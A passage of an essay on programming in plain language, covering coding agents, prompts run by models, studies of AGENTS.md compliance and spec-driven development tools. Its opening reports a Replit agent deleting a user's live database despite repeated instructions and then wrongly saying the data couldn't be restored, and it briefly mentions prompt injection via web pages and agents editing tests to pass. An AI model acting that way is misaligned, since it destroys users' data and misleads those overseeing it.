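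Agents can also do damage while they work. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor in software companies who isn't a professional programmer, spent more than a week building an application with Replit's agent. He repeatedly told it not to change anything without his permission. It still deleted his live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives, and wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data, which he later did. Lemkin's ban was only an instruction in the conversation, and models usually follow such instructions but not always. Replit responded by automatically separating the agent's development database from the live one, which protects the live data even when the agent ignores an instruction.

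None of these cases gives a completion rate for people without training. The 2025 experiment by Pickering and colleagues included people who couldn't program, but its tasks were small calculations that involved no user accounts or live data. Worked examples often helped in that experiment, and the shop owner could write some without knowing Python, such as "Ana ordered once, in January, and cancelled it, so she gets no email." An agent can turn that sentence into a test like the one that caught its earlier mistake.

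### Bennett's dilemma

Bennett doubts that any of this will open programming to everyone, and he thinks its advocates contradict themselves. They tell professionals that working with language models is a skill that takes a lot of practice, so anyone who delays will fall behind, but they tell everyone else that a person with no training can ask for software in plain language and get it. He argues that if the skill is necessary, the untrained person doesn't have it. She won't know how to write a technical specification, design a program, prepare instruction files for an agent or have several agents check one another's work.

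He expects she will usually get something obviously unsuitable. He worries more about a program that seems to work but fails much later, for example by exposing confidential records or making subtle errors in a company's financial model. The Lovable applications, which people had made before he wrote, closely fit the first example.

The two claims contradict each other only if they are about the same kind of software. Béchard compares Claude Code with Excel, which many people use for a household budget without being able to build a bank's financial model. Similarly, anyone might be able to make a site for a local club, while a payment system still takes training. The comparison seems right, but the danger remains, because a spreadsheet stays on its owner's computer unless she sends it to someone, whereas a web application may hold strangers' data from its first day. A beginner may not notice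 when she has moved from the easy kind of software to the hard kind.

Advocates could also reply that the tools require less and less skill. Béchard got stuck with earlier tools but not with Claude Code, and the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold between October 2025 and July 2026. If this continues, much of what Bennett lists may soon be unnecessary. But professionals would then have less reason to hurry, as Bennett himself points out, because the techniques they learn now would soon be out of date. He accepts that a tool everyone can use is possible in principle, if it removes what Brooks called the essential difficulty of software. He says only that advocates can't both promise such a tool and warn people about being left behind, and this reply gives up the warning.

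A third possibility is that the tools supply the skill the user lacks. Replit's separate databases guard against one kind of accident, and the agent that plays a demanding client guards against some kinds of poor work. As a counterexample, Bennett cites Cloudflare, a large internet company that used AI to rebuild Next.js, a popular website framework. One agent reviewed each change, another responded to the review, and people also did some checking. The first public release had security faults and couldn't run the basic application that Next.js creates by default.

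The people at Cloudflare were professionals, and they could reuse Next.js's large test suite. They listed the features they had rebuilt and copied tests for each one. One of those features was middleware, code that runs before a page loads and can check whether a visitor has logged in. Nobody copied the Next.js test for what happens when a middleware file lacks a part that the framework needs, because middleware already had other tests.

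## Prompts that a model carries out without source code, 2022 to 2026

When the shop owner asked an agent to change her Python program, the code still determined who got each email. In the most literal kind of natural-language programming, a model reads the instruction and carries it out each time the task comes up, and nobody writes a program for it.

Suppose the owner wants to answer angry customers first. For each new message, the shop's email software could send a model this text, with the message in place of the braces:

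```text
Answer YES if the customer who wrote this message is angry,
and NO otherwise.
Message: {message}
```

The email software reads the model's answer and sorts the inbox. It could also give the model a tool to move the messages directly. The software and the tool are ordinary source code, but that code contains no definition of anger.

Developers have put many prompts like this into their programs. *Prompting in the Wild* (2024), a study of how such prompts change over time, includes one in which the developer gives a model a list of search results and asks for a link to a data set "from a reputable website". A programmer would struggle to define "reputable" in Python. The same prompt ends with the instruction that the answer "MUST contain the url link only". The capitals make a wrong format less likely but can't rule it out, so the surrounding program still has to check the answer's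 format.

### Judging anger and adding invoices

A program that detects anger from a list of words such as "angry" would flag "I'm not angry, just curious" and miss "Third broken kettle. Wonderful." People recognize anger without being able to state a rule for it, and they disagree about borderline cases. A model has learned from a great deal of human writing, so it can often judge such messages much as a person would. A mistake only makes a customer wait a little longer for a reply.

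Adding up 10,000 invoices is a very different task, because only one total is correct. If a model got each addition right 99.99 percent of the time, it would have about a 37 percent chance of getting all 10,000 right, assuming its accuracy stayed constant. But *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models that were accurate at single additions slowly got worse as they kept a running total over many steps.

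Models can also get much shorter sums wrong. In an example from *ASTRA* (2026), a model found the 14 numbers it needed in a table but added them up to 48,154 instead of about 51,596. A short program got the answer right. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) asked models from 2024 and 2025 to add two numbers of up to 100 digits, and most made errors even at 20 digits. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run Python did much better, usually by writing a short script.

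Newer models probably add more accurately, but few people need them to add unaided because they can also write a script to do it. *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (2026) describes handing the calculation to Python or a database as a common way to get exact totals.

Many questions contain both kinds of task. *Cost-Aware Optimization for Agentic Query Execution* (2026) gives the example of asking whether a group of companies has exceptionally large revenue for its market. SQL adds up the revenue, and a model then judges whether the total is exceptional. In another example, a model classifies each company by sector once and writes the results into an SQL query. The database can then sort companies by sector without calling the model again.

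### Paying for every answer

Snowflake, a database company, lets customers put plain-language conditions into SQL. *Cortex AISQL* (2025) describes the system, which is in commercial use. The shop owner could use it like this:

```sql
SELECT id FROM messages
WHERE received >= DATE '2026-11-01'
  AND AI_FILTER('{0} is from an angry customer', messages.text);
```

The database can check the date itself but must call a model to judge each message. According to *Larch* (2026), model calls make up about 80 to 90 percent of the cost of such queries, and judging one row takes hundreds of microseconds, compared with nanoseconds for an ordinary condition. The database should therefore check the date first and not call the model on older messages. With two plain-language conditions, the better order depends on how many rows each one rejects. Databases usually estimate this from stored statistics, but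 *Compositional Online Learning for Semantic Data Processing Systems* (2026) points out that they have none for a condition written in English.

Matching two tables can take far more model calls. Comparing 1,000 complaints with 1,000 product descriptions one pair at a time would take a million. Snowflake turns some of these searches into classification tasks, where the model picks the matching products for each complaint, so the number of calls grows with the number of complaints.

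Repeating a procedure has a similar cost. An agent that repeats a 20-step website update 500 times may need 10,000 model calls. *Agentic Compilation* (2026) proposes having a model write the steps once in a form that ordinary software can run without further calls. *Compiled AI* (2026) takes a similar approach to business procedures and tests the generated code before use. The saved steps may stop working when the website changes, whereas a model that reads the page each time can often adapt.

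*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) suggests that some tasks need little judgment while they run. Its system, Baya, first writes a program for a web task and lets that program call a model if necessary. In 616 of 627 runs, the program never gave a model any content from the website. In the other 11, a model did jobs such as classifying subjective reviews, and could only return a value to the program. This design also improves security, because a web page can contain text meant to give the model new instructions, and a model without tools can do little to carry them out.

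### Finding and fixing a wrong answer

Asking a model each time also makes results less repeatable. If the owner saves generated code, its rules stay fixed, but if she saves a prompt instead, the model may give a different result for the same message tomorrow. Writing the rest of the task in a formal language doesn't prevent this. *AgentScript-Eval* (2026) tested programs in a business language for building agents and ran each one three times because the same program could produce different results.

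If the model misses the sarcastic message about the kettle, the owner can't look up the rule it used, since the prompt contains only the word "angry". She can ask the model for an explanation, but it may not match how the model reached the answer. She could add "Sarcasm counts as anger", which might fix that message but also move cheerful jokes to the top of the inbox. To find out, she has to run the new prompt on a collection of messages labeled with the right answers.

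*Prompts Are Programs Too!* (2024) reports that professional developers have the same trouble. Even after writing dozens of prompts and revising each many times, they struggled to predict how a model would respond to one. They also had to find representative examples to test on and decide how to score qualities such as tone. Tools can help with part of this. *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts* (2025) describes ChainForge, which runs a prompt on different models and compares the results. *PromptPex* (2025) presents a way to generate tests from a prompt automatically, though for the shop, someone would still have to decide whether sarcasm counts.

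### Nightjar

A Python program that contains a prompt usually also needs code to turn the program's data into text for the model and turn the answer back into data. Cheng, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs*, presented Nightjar, a system that removes most of this work by letting prompts read and change the program's variables. A Nightjar function for the shop might look like this:

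```python
@nightjar.fn
def find_urgent(messages):
    urgent = []
    for message in messages:
        """prompt
        If <message> is from an angry customer, add it to <urgent>.
        Save a one-line <:summary> of what the customer wants.
        """
        print(summary)
    return urgent
```

Angle brackets mark the prompt's variables, and the colon in `<:summary>` marks one that the model must set. Python runs the loop until it reaches the prompt, then hands control to a model. Nightjar shows the model the message and the list. If the model classifies the customer as angry, it has Nightjar run `urgent.append(message)`, which changes the actual list. It then has Nightjar set `summary`, and gets an error if it tries to finish without doing so. Python then continues with the `print` line. The model can also have Nightjar exit the loop, so a programmer can describe in English when the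 loop should stop.

Cheng and colleagues wrote 25 test programs and compared Nightjar with versions that converted the data by hand. They ran every program five times with each model and measured the share of checks it passed and its average running time.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nightjar | 85%, 25.9 s | 78%, 19.6 s |
| Conversion by hand | 78%, 8.0 s | 74%, 4.5 s |
| Conversion by hand, with a separate Python tool for the model | 66%, 36.8 s | 72%, 50.3 s |
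| Nightjar without Python-specific features | 60%, 55.6 s | 61%, 39.0 s |

Nightjar programs were about 40 percent shorter on average than the manual versions. Cheng and colleagues report that they took 0.4 to 4.3 times as long to run. The low end is relative to manual versions that had the Python tool. Nightjar took three to four times as long as the plain manual versions.

Some of the gain in accuracy depends on how the team wrote the manual versions. One test program keeps a record of which research papers cite which, and users change it with requests in English. The manual version had the model rewrite the entire record after each change, which makes copying errors more likely. It passed 33 percent of its checks. The Nightjar version let the model change a single entry and passed 83 percent. A programmer could have written the manual version to allow this too, with more code.

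The version in the table's last row comes closest to running prose without code, because the model could only make simple requests, such as reading or setting a variable. That version failed partly because some tasks needed special features of Python. The standard version, which lets the model write small pieces of Python that Nightjar runs immediately, still failed 15 to 22 percent of the checks, far too many for sending invoices. Newer models would probably do better. Cheng and colleagues also warn that their safeguards are incomplete, which matters because a model that misreads a prompt can now change the program's data directly.

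*LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues that the program should determine the order of the steps and enforce the rules, and call a model only where a step needs reasoning. Guarantees about the procedure then come from the code and are "not begged from the model". In the shop's case, Python would remove unsubscribed customers before any prompt ran. If the model misjudged anger, it could still put a message in the wrong place, but it couldn't email someone who had opted out.

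### Instruction files for agents

Many repositories also contain prose instructions for coding agents, in a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that an agent reads at the start of every session. The file might give the command that runs the tests or list files the agent must not edit. These instructions influence how the agent changes the project's code, but the code still determines what the software does.

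*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) checked 22,854 popular, active GitHub repositories in October 2026 and found instruction files for coding agents in 26 percent of them. A typical project's instructions were 818 words long, and 82 percent of these projects had edited theirs after creating them. About half had a rule about verifying work before calling it finished. Most individual instructions were given without a reason. Developers keep these files in version control with the code, and the files meet the first section's definition of maintained artifacts.

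Agents don't follow instructions the way a computer follows code. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, wrote scripts to check 2,053 instructions from real projects against changes that agents had made. Agents followed 54 percent of the instructions every time they applied and never followed 37 percent. The evidence for any one instruction is thin, since half of them applied to three changes or fewer. Some scripts were also wrong. In a sample that the researchers inspected, only 71 percent checked the instruction correctly.

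In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) added one rule to the instruction files for 86 tasks, requiring the agent to put a certain comment in every Python function it added or changed. They worded the rule in four ways and counted a session as compliant only if every such function had the comment.

| Wording of the rule | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
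| Add the comment to every function you change | 78.0% | 71.6% |
| The same, with a reason | 77.2% | 49.4% |
| If you change a function, add the comment | 64.2% | 35.6% |
| Never change a function without adding the comment | 70.7% | 17.3% |

All four wordings require the same comments. In COBOL, a programmer can leave out the optional words in `IS GREATER THAN` without changing what the program does, but here a rewording cut Sonnet's compliance by 54 points. The best wording also varied between models. With gpt-oss-120b, an open model in a different agent, giving a reason raised compliance from 7 to 20 percent. Tsuchida and colleagues tried only one sentence of each type, so the differences may come partly from those particular sentences. A short script that rejects functions without the comment would enforce such a mechanical rule more dependably than any of the four wordings.

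### Whether the files help

An agent can follow instructions without doing better work. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 138 real programming tasks with the developers' own instruction file, a model-generated file, or no file. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 percent on average and the generated ones lowered it by 2 percent, but neither difference from having no file was statistically significant. The generated files increased costs by more than 20 percent, and the developers' files by up to 19 percent.

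The agents did follow many of the instructions. They used uv, a tool for installing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which helps explain the cost. Many files contained an overview of the project, but the overviews didn't help agents find the relevant code sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only instructions that the agent needs and can't find elsewhere in the project.

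*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found that context files had no measurable effect on correctness in 288 runs. Claude Code succeeded in 53 percent of its attempts without a file and 56 percent with one. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, succeeded in 59 percent without a file and 57 percent with one. When agents narrowly failed, they had usually made a programming mistake that no fact in the file would have prevented. But the experiment used at most 17 tasks per agent, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

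One file, which included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes, did seem to save time. With it, Claude Code ran the full suite less often and finished about 24 percent sooner. This result comes from only five tasks, but it makes sense, because an agent can't tell how slow the tests are until it has run them. Voria and colleagues also cite a study by Lulla and colleagues in which agents finished about 29 percent sooner in projects with an AGENTS.md file. The effect on cost and time may therefore depend a good deal on what the file contains.

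Skills, folders of instructions that an agent loads for particular tasks, have produced larger gains. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and agent on 87 tasks and found that skills selected by people raised the average success rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent. The gain was 29 percentage points in natural science and 12 in software engineering. The paper suggests that models benefit most where their training covered less of the specialized procedure. That fits the weak results for AGENTS.md files, since training already covers a lot of ordinary programming.

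The average gain probably overstates the effect of a typical skill, because the team building the benchmark rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Skills can also include scripts, so not all of the improvement comes from prose. When three of the agents wrote their own skills before starting, they did 8 to 12 points worse than with no skills, partly because some of their instructions were wrong but stated with confidence.

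Researchers have begun to apply software testing methods to these texts. *Skill Coverage* (2026) measures how many of the behaviours described in a skill have been tested, much as programmers measure which lines of code their tests run. *From Anatomy to Smells* (2026) looks for signs of poor quality in skill files and tracks how long those signs persist.

### Interfaces made while someone uses them

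Models can also generate the user interface. In September 2025 Anthropic released a temporary preview called "Imagine with Claude", in which Claude generated software as the user interacted with it. According to Anthropic, "no code is prewritten". That November, Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues (2025) announced in *Generative UI* that Google was adding custom interfaces, made for individual requests, to its Gemini app and search. Someone who asks about fractals might get an interactive page with sliders for drawing them.

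Google's system still produces source code, because the model writes a web page that the user's browser runs, but the user never has to see or keep that code. In a study by Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues (2026), also called *Generative UI*, people preferred such pages to ordinary formatted answers 83 percent of the time. The comparison left out waiting time, which was often a minute or two, and the pages occasionally contained errors. That delay may be acceptable for a lesson on fractals, but a shop assistant who opens the same order form 200 times a day needs it to appear at once, with its buttons in the same place.

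Runway, which makes video-generation models, removed the web page as well. *Solaris* (Alaluf, Geyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates each frame of the interface as an image. A language model determines what a click or drag should do, and a video model draws the result. In one example, a user drags a shirt onto a picture of herself, and the picture then shows her wearing it. Nobody programmed that action, and the same drag can do something else in another scene.

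In Runway's own study, 250 people compared Solaris with interfaces that Claude Opus 5 coded from the same starting image. They judged Solaris better at following the instruction in 62 percent of comparisons and the coded version better in 25 percent. The examples included objects floating upward and a camera panning down from a lighthouse, which suit a video model much better than a web page.

Alaluf and colleagues acknowledge that Solaris has trouble keeping text stable and legible, that it can be convincingly wrong, and that long sessions may lose coherence. Generating every frame also costs more than serving a prebuilt page. A customer could use Solaris to see how a lamp would look in her living room, but when she buys it, the shop needs ordinary code to calculate the price, charge her card once and record the order.

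## Specifications kept in place of code, from late 2025

A shop needs ordinary code to charge a customer's card, but its owner may not need to maintain that code. She could keep a written description of the program and have a model generate the code from it, as GitHub Next had tried with SpecLang. From late 2025 several companies released tools for what they called spec-driven development, and some said specifications would replace code as the main thing programmers work on.

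### Three levels

Böckeler (2025), in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, tried three of these tools and found that the term covered quite different ways of working. She distinguished three levels by what happens to the spec once the code exists. For the shop's email to lapsed customers, they would look like this:

- Spec-first: a programmer writes a page about the email, has an agent implement it, and may then throw the page away. Later changes start from the code or from a new page.
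- Spec-anchored: the team keeps the page and updates it whenever the email feature changes. People can still edit the code too.
- Spec-as-source: people edit only the page, and a model changes the code to match.

Every approach Böckeler found was at least spec-first. The toolmakers often left open how anyone should maintain the specs later.

Piskala (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development*, uses the same levels and recommends the spec-anchored one for most software that has to last. Its weakness is that people change the code and forget the spec. One remedy is to write parts of the spec so that a computer can run them as tests. Cucumber, a testing tool that predates language models, does this with sentences in a fixed pattern:

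```gherkin
Scenario: A customer cancelled her only order
  Given Ana placed one order and cancelled it
  When the shop emails its lapsed customers
  Then Ana gets no email
```

A programmer or an agent writes a little code to connect each kind of sentence to the shop's program. If somebody later changes the program so that Ana gets the email, the test fails, and the team has to correct either the code or the scenario.

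This works only if people also update the tests. In *Spec-Driven Development*, Eisele (October 2026) described changing a shopping cart policy from 30 days to 90 in a design document. The old tests still passed and every numbered requirement was still linked to its test, but nobody had changed the tests' expected results.

Piskala also points out that spec-as-source is already normal in some fields. Engineers who write engine control software draw their algorithms as block diagrams in Simulink and test them there by simulation. A certified generator then turns the diagrams into C code, which nobody edits by hand. But a Simulink diagram is a formal model, like the ones GeneXus used, so its success doesn't show that a page of English can do the same job.

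### What the tools keep

Amazon's Kiro mostly stays at the first level. In October 2026, its home page, *Move beyond AI coding to agentic engineering*, promised to turn prompts into "executable specs". Kiro writes a list of requirements, a design and a sequence of tasks, and agents carry out the tasks by changing ordinary source code. Böckeler found examples of using these documents for a single task, but none of maintaining them across several.

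GitHub describes Spec Kit in more ambitious terms, writing that "maintaining software means evolving specifications". According to Liberty's *GitHub Spec Kit* (2026), the kit sets up four kinds of document: a "constitution" of rules for the whole project, a spec, a plan and a list of tasks. Liberty calls them the single source of truth. But when Böckeler used Spec Kit, it started a new branch for every spec. A branch is a separate copy of a project for working on one change, which teams usually merge back into the project when the change is finished. She concluded that the spec was meant to last only as long as the change request, which makes Spec Kit spec-first as well.

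Her trials didn't make her want to keep the documents longer. Kiro turned one small bug into four "user stories" with 16 acceptance criteria. Spec Kit produced eight files for a medium-sized feature, many of them repetitive. Its agent took notes on the existing classes, then treated those notes as new requirements and generated the classes again. "I'd rather review code than all these markdown files," she wrote. The tools have changed since she used them in September 2025, but people still describe the practice in much the same way. Microsoft's *Spec-Driven Development* (2026), from June, calls it a spec-first approach. In November the programmer Jeremy Miller wrote in *What I think so far about Spec Driven Development* (2026) that he thought the most common use was "just" writing more detailed and structured text files, hopefully with a review before an agent gets them.

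Writing the spec first has some support, even if nobody keeps it. Böckeler often writes one first herself. Piskala reports that controlled studies found up to 50 percent fewer errors when people had refined the specs, but cites only two articles for this, on a trade site and a company's developer blog, so the number deserves little weight.

Some teams keep their prompts. *Structured-Prompt-Driven Development (SPDD)* describes a workflow in which a team stores its prompts in version control and changes them together with the code. Böckeler classes this workflow as spec-anchored.

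Of the three tools Böckeler tried, only the Tessl Framework attempted spec-as-source. According to Tessl, a typical spec described a software component, listed its capabilities with linked tests, and explained how other code should call it. The generated file could begin with the comment `GENERATED FROM SPEC - DO NOT EDIT`. Each spec corresponded to one file of code, which left the model less to interpret than a spec for a whole application would. Even so, the results differed when Böckeler generated the code several times from the same spec. She made the spec more and more specific to get more repeatable code, which reminded her how hard it is to write a complete and unambiguous specification.

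Tessl paused work on the Framework before the end of 2025 and removed it from its command-line tool because it wanted to concentrate on its registry and on integration with other agents, according to the conference page for *Coding Agents Don't Scale Themselves. Neither Do Your Teams* (Debois, 2026). In January 2026 the company's founder announced a package manager and evaluations for agent skills (Podjarny, 2026). This business decision to pause the Framework doesn't prove that the method failed, but it halted the best-known attempt to use it.

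### A library with no code

A much smaller experiment did get people to use software that came without code. In January 2026 Drew Breunig published whenwords, a library that turns a computer's record of a time into a phrase such as "5 hours ago". A library is normally code for other programs to use, but whenwords consisted of a prose spec, about 750 tests and a paragraph of instructions (Breunig, 2026, *Learnings from a No-Code Library*). A user filled in a programming language and a location, then pasted the paragraph into a coding agent, which wrote the library.

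Each test pairs an input with its expected output, and the tests are stored as plain data so that they work with any programming language. They matter because a phrase like "5 hours ago" depends on many small choices. After 90 minutes, for example, the library could return "1 hour ago" or "2 hours ago". The spec has a rounding rule, and the tests apply it to particular times. If an agent misreads the rule, some of the tests will probably fail, and the agent can correct its code.

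By March the project had more than 1,000 stars on GitHub, and users were reporting problems and proposing changes as they would for any other project. One pointed out that a test's expected result violated the spec's rounding rule. This error could be found without reading an implementation because it was a contradiction between the spec and the tests, the two things Breunig maintained.

However, the 750 tests Breunig maintained are formal. The library is unusually easy to test, since the same numbers always give the same phrase and nothing else happens. An email program is harder to test because it depends on stored orders and a sent email cannot be undone. Breunig called whenwords a toy. When he looked at larger projects of the same kind, including Anthropic's C compiler, he noticed that they all relied on large existing test suites.

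Two months after publishing whenwords, he said "I got this wrong" about the idea that specs and tests go in and code comes out. Writing the code raises questions that nobody thought of while writing the spec, and the answers should go back into the spec. Kent Beck, who developed the practice of writing tests before code, had complained in *Fragments* (2026) that descriptions of spec-driven development emphasize writing the whole specification before implementing any of it.

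Breunig then built a tool, Plumb, to put the answers back into the spec. Suppose an agent writes the shop's email program and decides that a cancelled order doesn't count. When someone tries to commit the change, Plumb compares the new code with the old, reads the conversation with the agent, and lists the decisions it finds. It blocks the commit until a person has approved, edited or rejected each one. It then adds the approved decisions to the spec and reports which requirements have no test. GitHub Next had wanted something like this for SpecLang.

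Plumb uses language models to find the decisions, and Breunig admits that this is fuzzy, so it may miss some. A quick fix can also produce five decisions to review. He describes Plumb as a proof of concept and hasn't tried it on large projects. In Böckeler's terms, he had moved from spec-as-source to spec-anchored development, because Plumb is designed for people and agents to keep working on the code.

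### Symphony in Haskell

OpenAI offered a larger program, Symphony, in a similar way. Symphony takes tasks from Linear, a service teams use to track their work, and assigns them to coding agents. OpenAI published an implementation in Elixir and a long specification, and invited people to have an agent build Symphony from the specification in any programming language.

The programmer Gabriella Gonzalez took up the invitation and published the result in March 2026 in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code*, on her blog Haskell for all. She asked Claude Code for a Haskell version of Symphony. It had several bugs, which she had Claude fix one after another. Once the error messages stopped, she gave Symphony a sample task, creating an empty repository, but the agent it started ran without making any progress.

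She also objected to what the spec contained. One section lists the fields that Symphony stores about each session, with the type of each, much as a database definition would. Another is a start-up procedure written as a function, complete with variable names. The rule for how long to wait before retrying a failed task is a formula:

`delay = min(10000 * 2^(attempt - 1), agent.max_retry_backoff_ms)`

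The delay is in milliseconds, and the default maximum is 300,000, or five minutes. The first retry therefore comes after 10 seconds, the second after 20 and the fifth after 160. From the sixth on, the wait is always the maximum. The specification also includes a "cheat sheet" that repeats earlier settings, with a note that the repetition is intentional "so a coding agent can implement the config layer quickly".

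Gonzalez uses this to argue more generally that a spec must turn into code, or something very like it such as highly structured and formal English, before an agent can reliably generate a working program from it. The spec has to state exactly whatever affects whether the program works. Writing it therefore takes the work that people hoped to avoid by replacing code with specs, which they assumed would be simpler. If they leave out the exactness, the agent has to guess, and the program becomes unreliable. She quotes Dijkstra's point that changing an interface can add work on both sides.

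Her second complaint is about how people write specs. "Specifications were never meant to be time-saving devices," she writes. Writing one takes time and is supposed to make people think before they start coding. A company that adopts specs to deliver software faster has removed the reason to write them carefully. She thinks Symphony's spec reads like something an agent wrote.

The formula could be written just as precisely in ordinary English: "Wait ten seconds after the first failure, double the wait after each further failure, and never wait more than five minutes." The main argument is therefore overstated, since an exact spec needn't look like code. But it is right that the spec has to include the same decisions, and that somebody has to make them.

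The failed build is weaker evidence than the text of the spec. Gonzalez reports one attempt with one agent, and she doesn't sort the bugs by cause. A more detailed spec would have helped if the original left something open and Claude guessed wrong, but not if the spec was clear and Claude made a programming mistake. Her other example, the data storage format YAML, has the same difficulty. YAML has a very detailed specification and a public test suite, yet most programs that read it still don't follow the specification completely. That suggests detail doesn't ensure a correct implementation, which is a separate problem from specs turning into code.

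Some readers said that a more common language would have worked better. Gonzalez replied that trouble with Haskell would show how poorly agents generalize beyond their training data. Models have improved a good deal since March 2026, and one might now build a working Symphony in Haskell on the first attempt. That would answer her doubts about reliability, but the spec would still be just as much like code.

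Some advocates of specs agree with Gonzalez that specs can end up reading like code. Piskala warns that a spec like this has gone too far. These advocates blame the writer for including too much, while Gonzalez thinks the writer had no choice. The cheat sheet supports her to some extent, since its stated purpose is to help an agent, but it doesn't show that an agent would have failed without it.

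Rickard, in *The Spec Layer*, thinks the argument is strongest against tools like Tessl's, where people edit the spec rather than the code. It applies less to a spec-first team, which can leave its spec vague because it will correct the code afterwards.

### What goes without saying

CodeSpeak, a company whose tool generates code from English, starts from the opposite premise. *Spec-Driven Code Evolution*, part of the company's documentation, holds that much of an ordinary program consists of details that "go without saying for humans", which programmers had to write down only because machines couldn't work them out. In the shop's case, few people would need to be told that the email should have a subject line or go to the address in the customer's account.

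To add a feature, a person adds lines to the spec and rebuilds, and CodeSpeak turns the difference between the old and new specs into a matching change in the code. Deleting lines removes a feature. A command called `codespeak takeover` reads an existing program and writes a spec for it, which people are then supposed to edit instead of the code. As a spec grows, they can split it into modules that import one another.

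People fix the spec when it is the cause of the wrong behaviour. If the spec is right and the code is wrong, they use `codespeak change`, which repairs the code without changing the spec. Such a repair exists only in the code, as the model's guesses did in SpecLang, so a team still has to keep the code.

CodeSpeak reports that specs are typically five to ten times shorter than the code, and gives the example of 23 added lines of spec that produced 221 lines of code. These are the company's own figures, and they don't show how many of the 221 lines did what the writer wanted. The ratio also doesn't refute Gonzalez, because a text can be much shorter than a program and still be code in a more compact language. Symphony's spec was about one-sixth as long as the Elixir code, which is within CodeSpeak's range, and it was full of fields and formulas.

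Andrey Breslav, who created CodeSpeak and earlier led the design of the programming language Kotlin, accepts that conclusion. In March 2026 he replied to critics in a Hacker News thread started by the user souvlakee. If code means the main text that people use to tell machines and one another how a system works, he wrote, "then CodeSpeak specs will become code, and CodeSpeak will be a compiler". He also denied that determinism in itself was what mattered. He and Gonzalez therefore disagree mostly about how much the writer of a spec can safely leave out.

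CodeSpeak has changed how it describes its product. In January 2026, its *Programming in plain English. At scale* described a programming language based on plain English, which background agents would translate into Python or Kotlin. "Nobody needs to write application code by hand," it said. In October 2026 the documentation still told users, "You maintain the spec, not the code," below a warning that the software was an early test version.

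By late September, CodeSpeak's home page, *Human intent is all that matters*, described an "Agentic Engineering Toolkit" instead. In this version, people talk to their usual coding agent while CodeSpeak extracts requirements from the conversation, links each one to the code, and checks them whenever something changes. It also updates the requirements as the system changes. The automatic capture of requirements had not yet launched. On the page, CodeSpeak still describes writing programs in structured human language and promises that people can review requirements without a full code review. But because the requirements follow the code, this approach is spec-anchored, and the agent still edits the source code.

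Within about a year, Tessl, Breunig and CodeSpeak all moved away from treating the spec as the only source. Two of them are companies looking for customers, and most programmers already have code and an agent, so demand may explain the change just as well as any technical obstacle.

The premise about unspoken details holds as long as nearly everyone would fill a gap in the same way. That is true of subject lines but not of cancelled orders, and the spec looks equally complete to its writer whichever one it leaves out.

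### An agent that writes itself again

Another reply to Gonzalez is that many choices don't matter, so a spec can leave them open on purpose. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (Monperrus, 2026) gives an example, a 926-word specification for a coding agent, written by a language model. It covers the commands and settings the agent accepts, how the agent should handle errors and long conversations, and the loop in which it calls tools and reads their results.

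Monperrus gave this text to Claude Code, running the model Sonnet 4.6, with the instruction "implement the spec in a single python file". It produced a working agent that needed no editing by hand. He then gave the new agent the same spec and instruction, and it wrote another agent. He checked both programs against the spec by hand and found that they satisfied it.

He compares this with a compiler that can compile itself, a traditional milestone for new programming languages. He concludes that the specification is the program, so the implementation is disposable and reviewers should spend their time on the specification.

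The comparison with compilers makes the experiment look stronger than it is. Compiler writers can have a compiler translate its own source twice and compare the two results byte for byte. Two agents written by a model will differ in their text, so someone has to compare their behavior, and Monperrus reports manual inspection of two generations and no test suite. A simple coding agent is also an easy program to generate, because it is mostly a loop around a language model that does the difficult part, and training data probably contains many such loops. Monperrus says that weaker models fail at the task and that it is unknown whether the method works for specs of 10,000 or 100,000 words. He is somewhat encouraged by Attractor, a project by the company StrongDM that published a spec of about 34,900 words and no code, but publishing a spec doesn't show how well other people's implementations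 of it work.

Still, the result counts against the strongest form of Gonzalez's claim, because 926 words of prose were enough, at least on inspection, to get two working programs. How each program arranges its functions doesn't affect its users. Monperrus advises writers to name only inputs, outputs and conditions, and to treat whatever the spec doesn't describe as deliberately undefined. He considers a sentence too detailed if it names a data structure or a library, and much of Symphony's spec would be too detailed by that standard.

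Deliberate gaps are safe only when somebody has thought about them, and the shop owner had simply forgotten about cancelled orders.

A short spec can be enough if tests cover the gaps that matter. The best example is whenwords, because its tests are numerous, exact and independent of any implementation. An agent that writes both the code and the tests could change a test so that the code passes. In *Recent Changes*, Fowler (2026) summarizes Matteo Vaccari's November argument that developers should keep their main tests as human-readable data, partly because such data is easier to protect from agents. The shop owner could keep a table of invented customers with a column for whether each should get the email. She could check every row without reading Python, and reuse the table if a model rewrote the program in another language.

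The owner would still have to think of the right rows. Monperrus suggests giving a spec to two models separately and comparing what their programs do. If one program emails Ana and the other doesn't, the spec leaves Ana's case open, and the owner can decide what should happen and add a row. If both models make the same guess, the comparison won't reveal the gap.

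## How much a description must say

The shop owner could prevent every wrong guess by writing down all her decisions, but then she would be doing much of the work she wanted to hand over. How much she has to write depends on why she left each detail out. In *Position*, Eitan Wagner, Elisha Rosensweig and Omri Abend distinguish four levels of detail, which they call the ladder of specification. The first two are the kinds of underspecification described in the first section, and the email to lapsed customers can illustrate all four:

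- Indifference, if the owner doesn't care how the program counts three months.
- Reliance on inference, as with the unsubscribed customers.
- Full specification. The text states every relevant detail, as the Python program does.
- Overspecification. She writes "90 days, not three calendar months". The last four words add nothing, but they make a misreading less likely.

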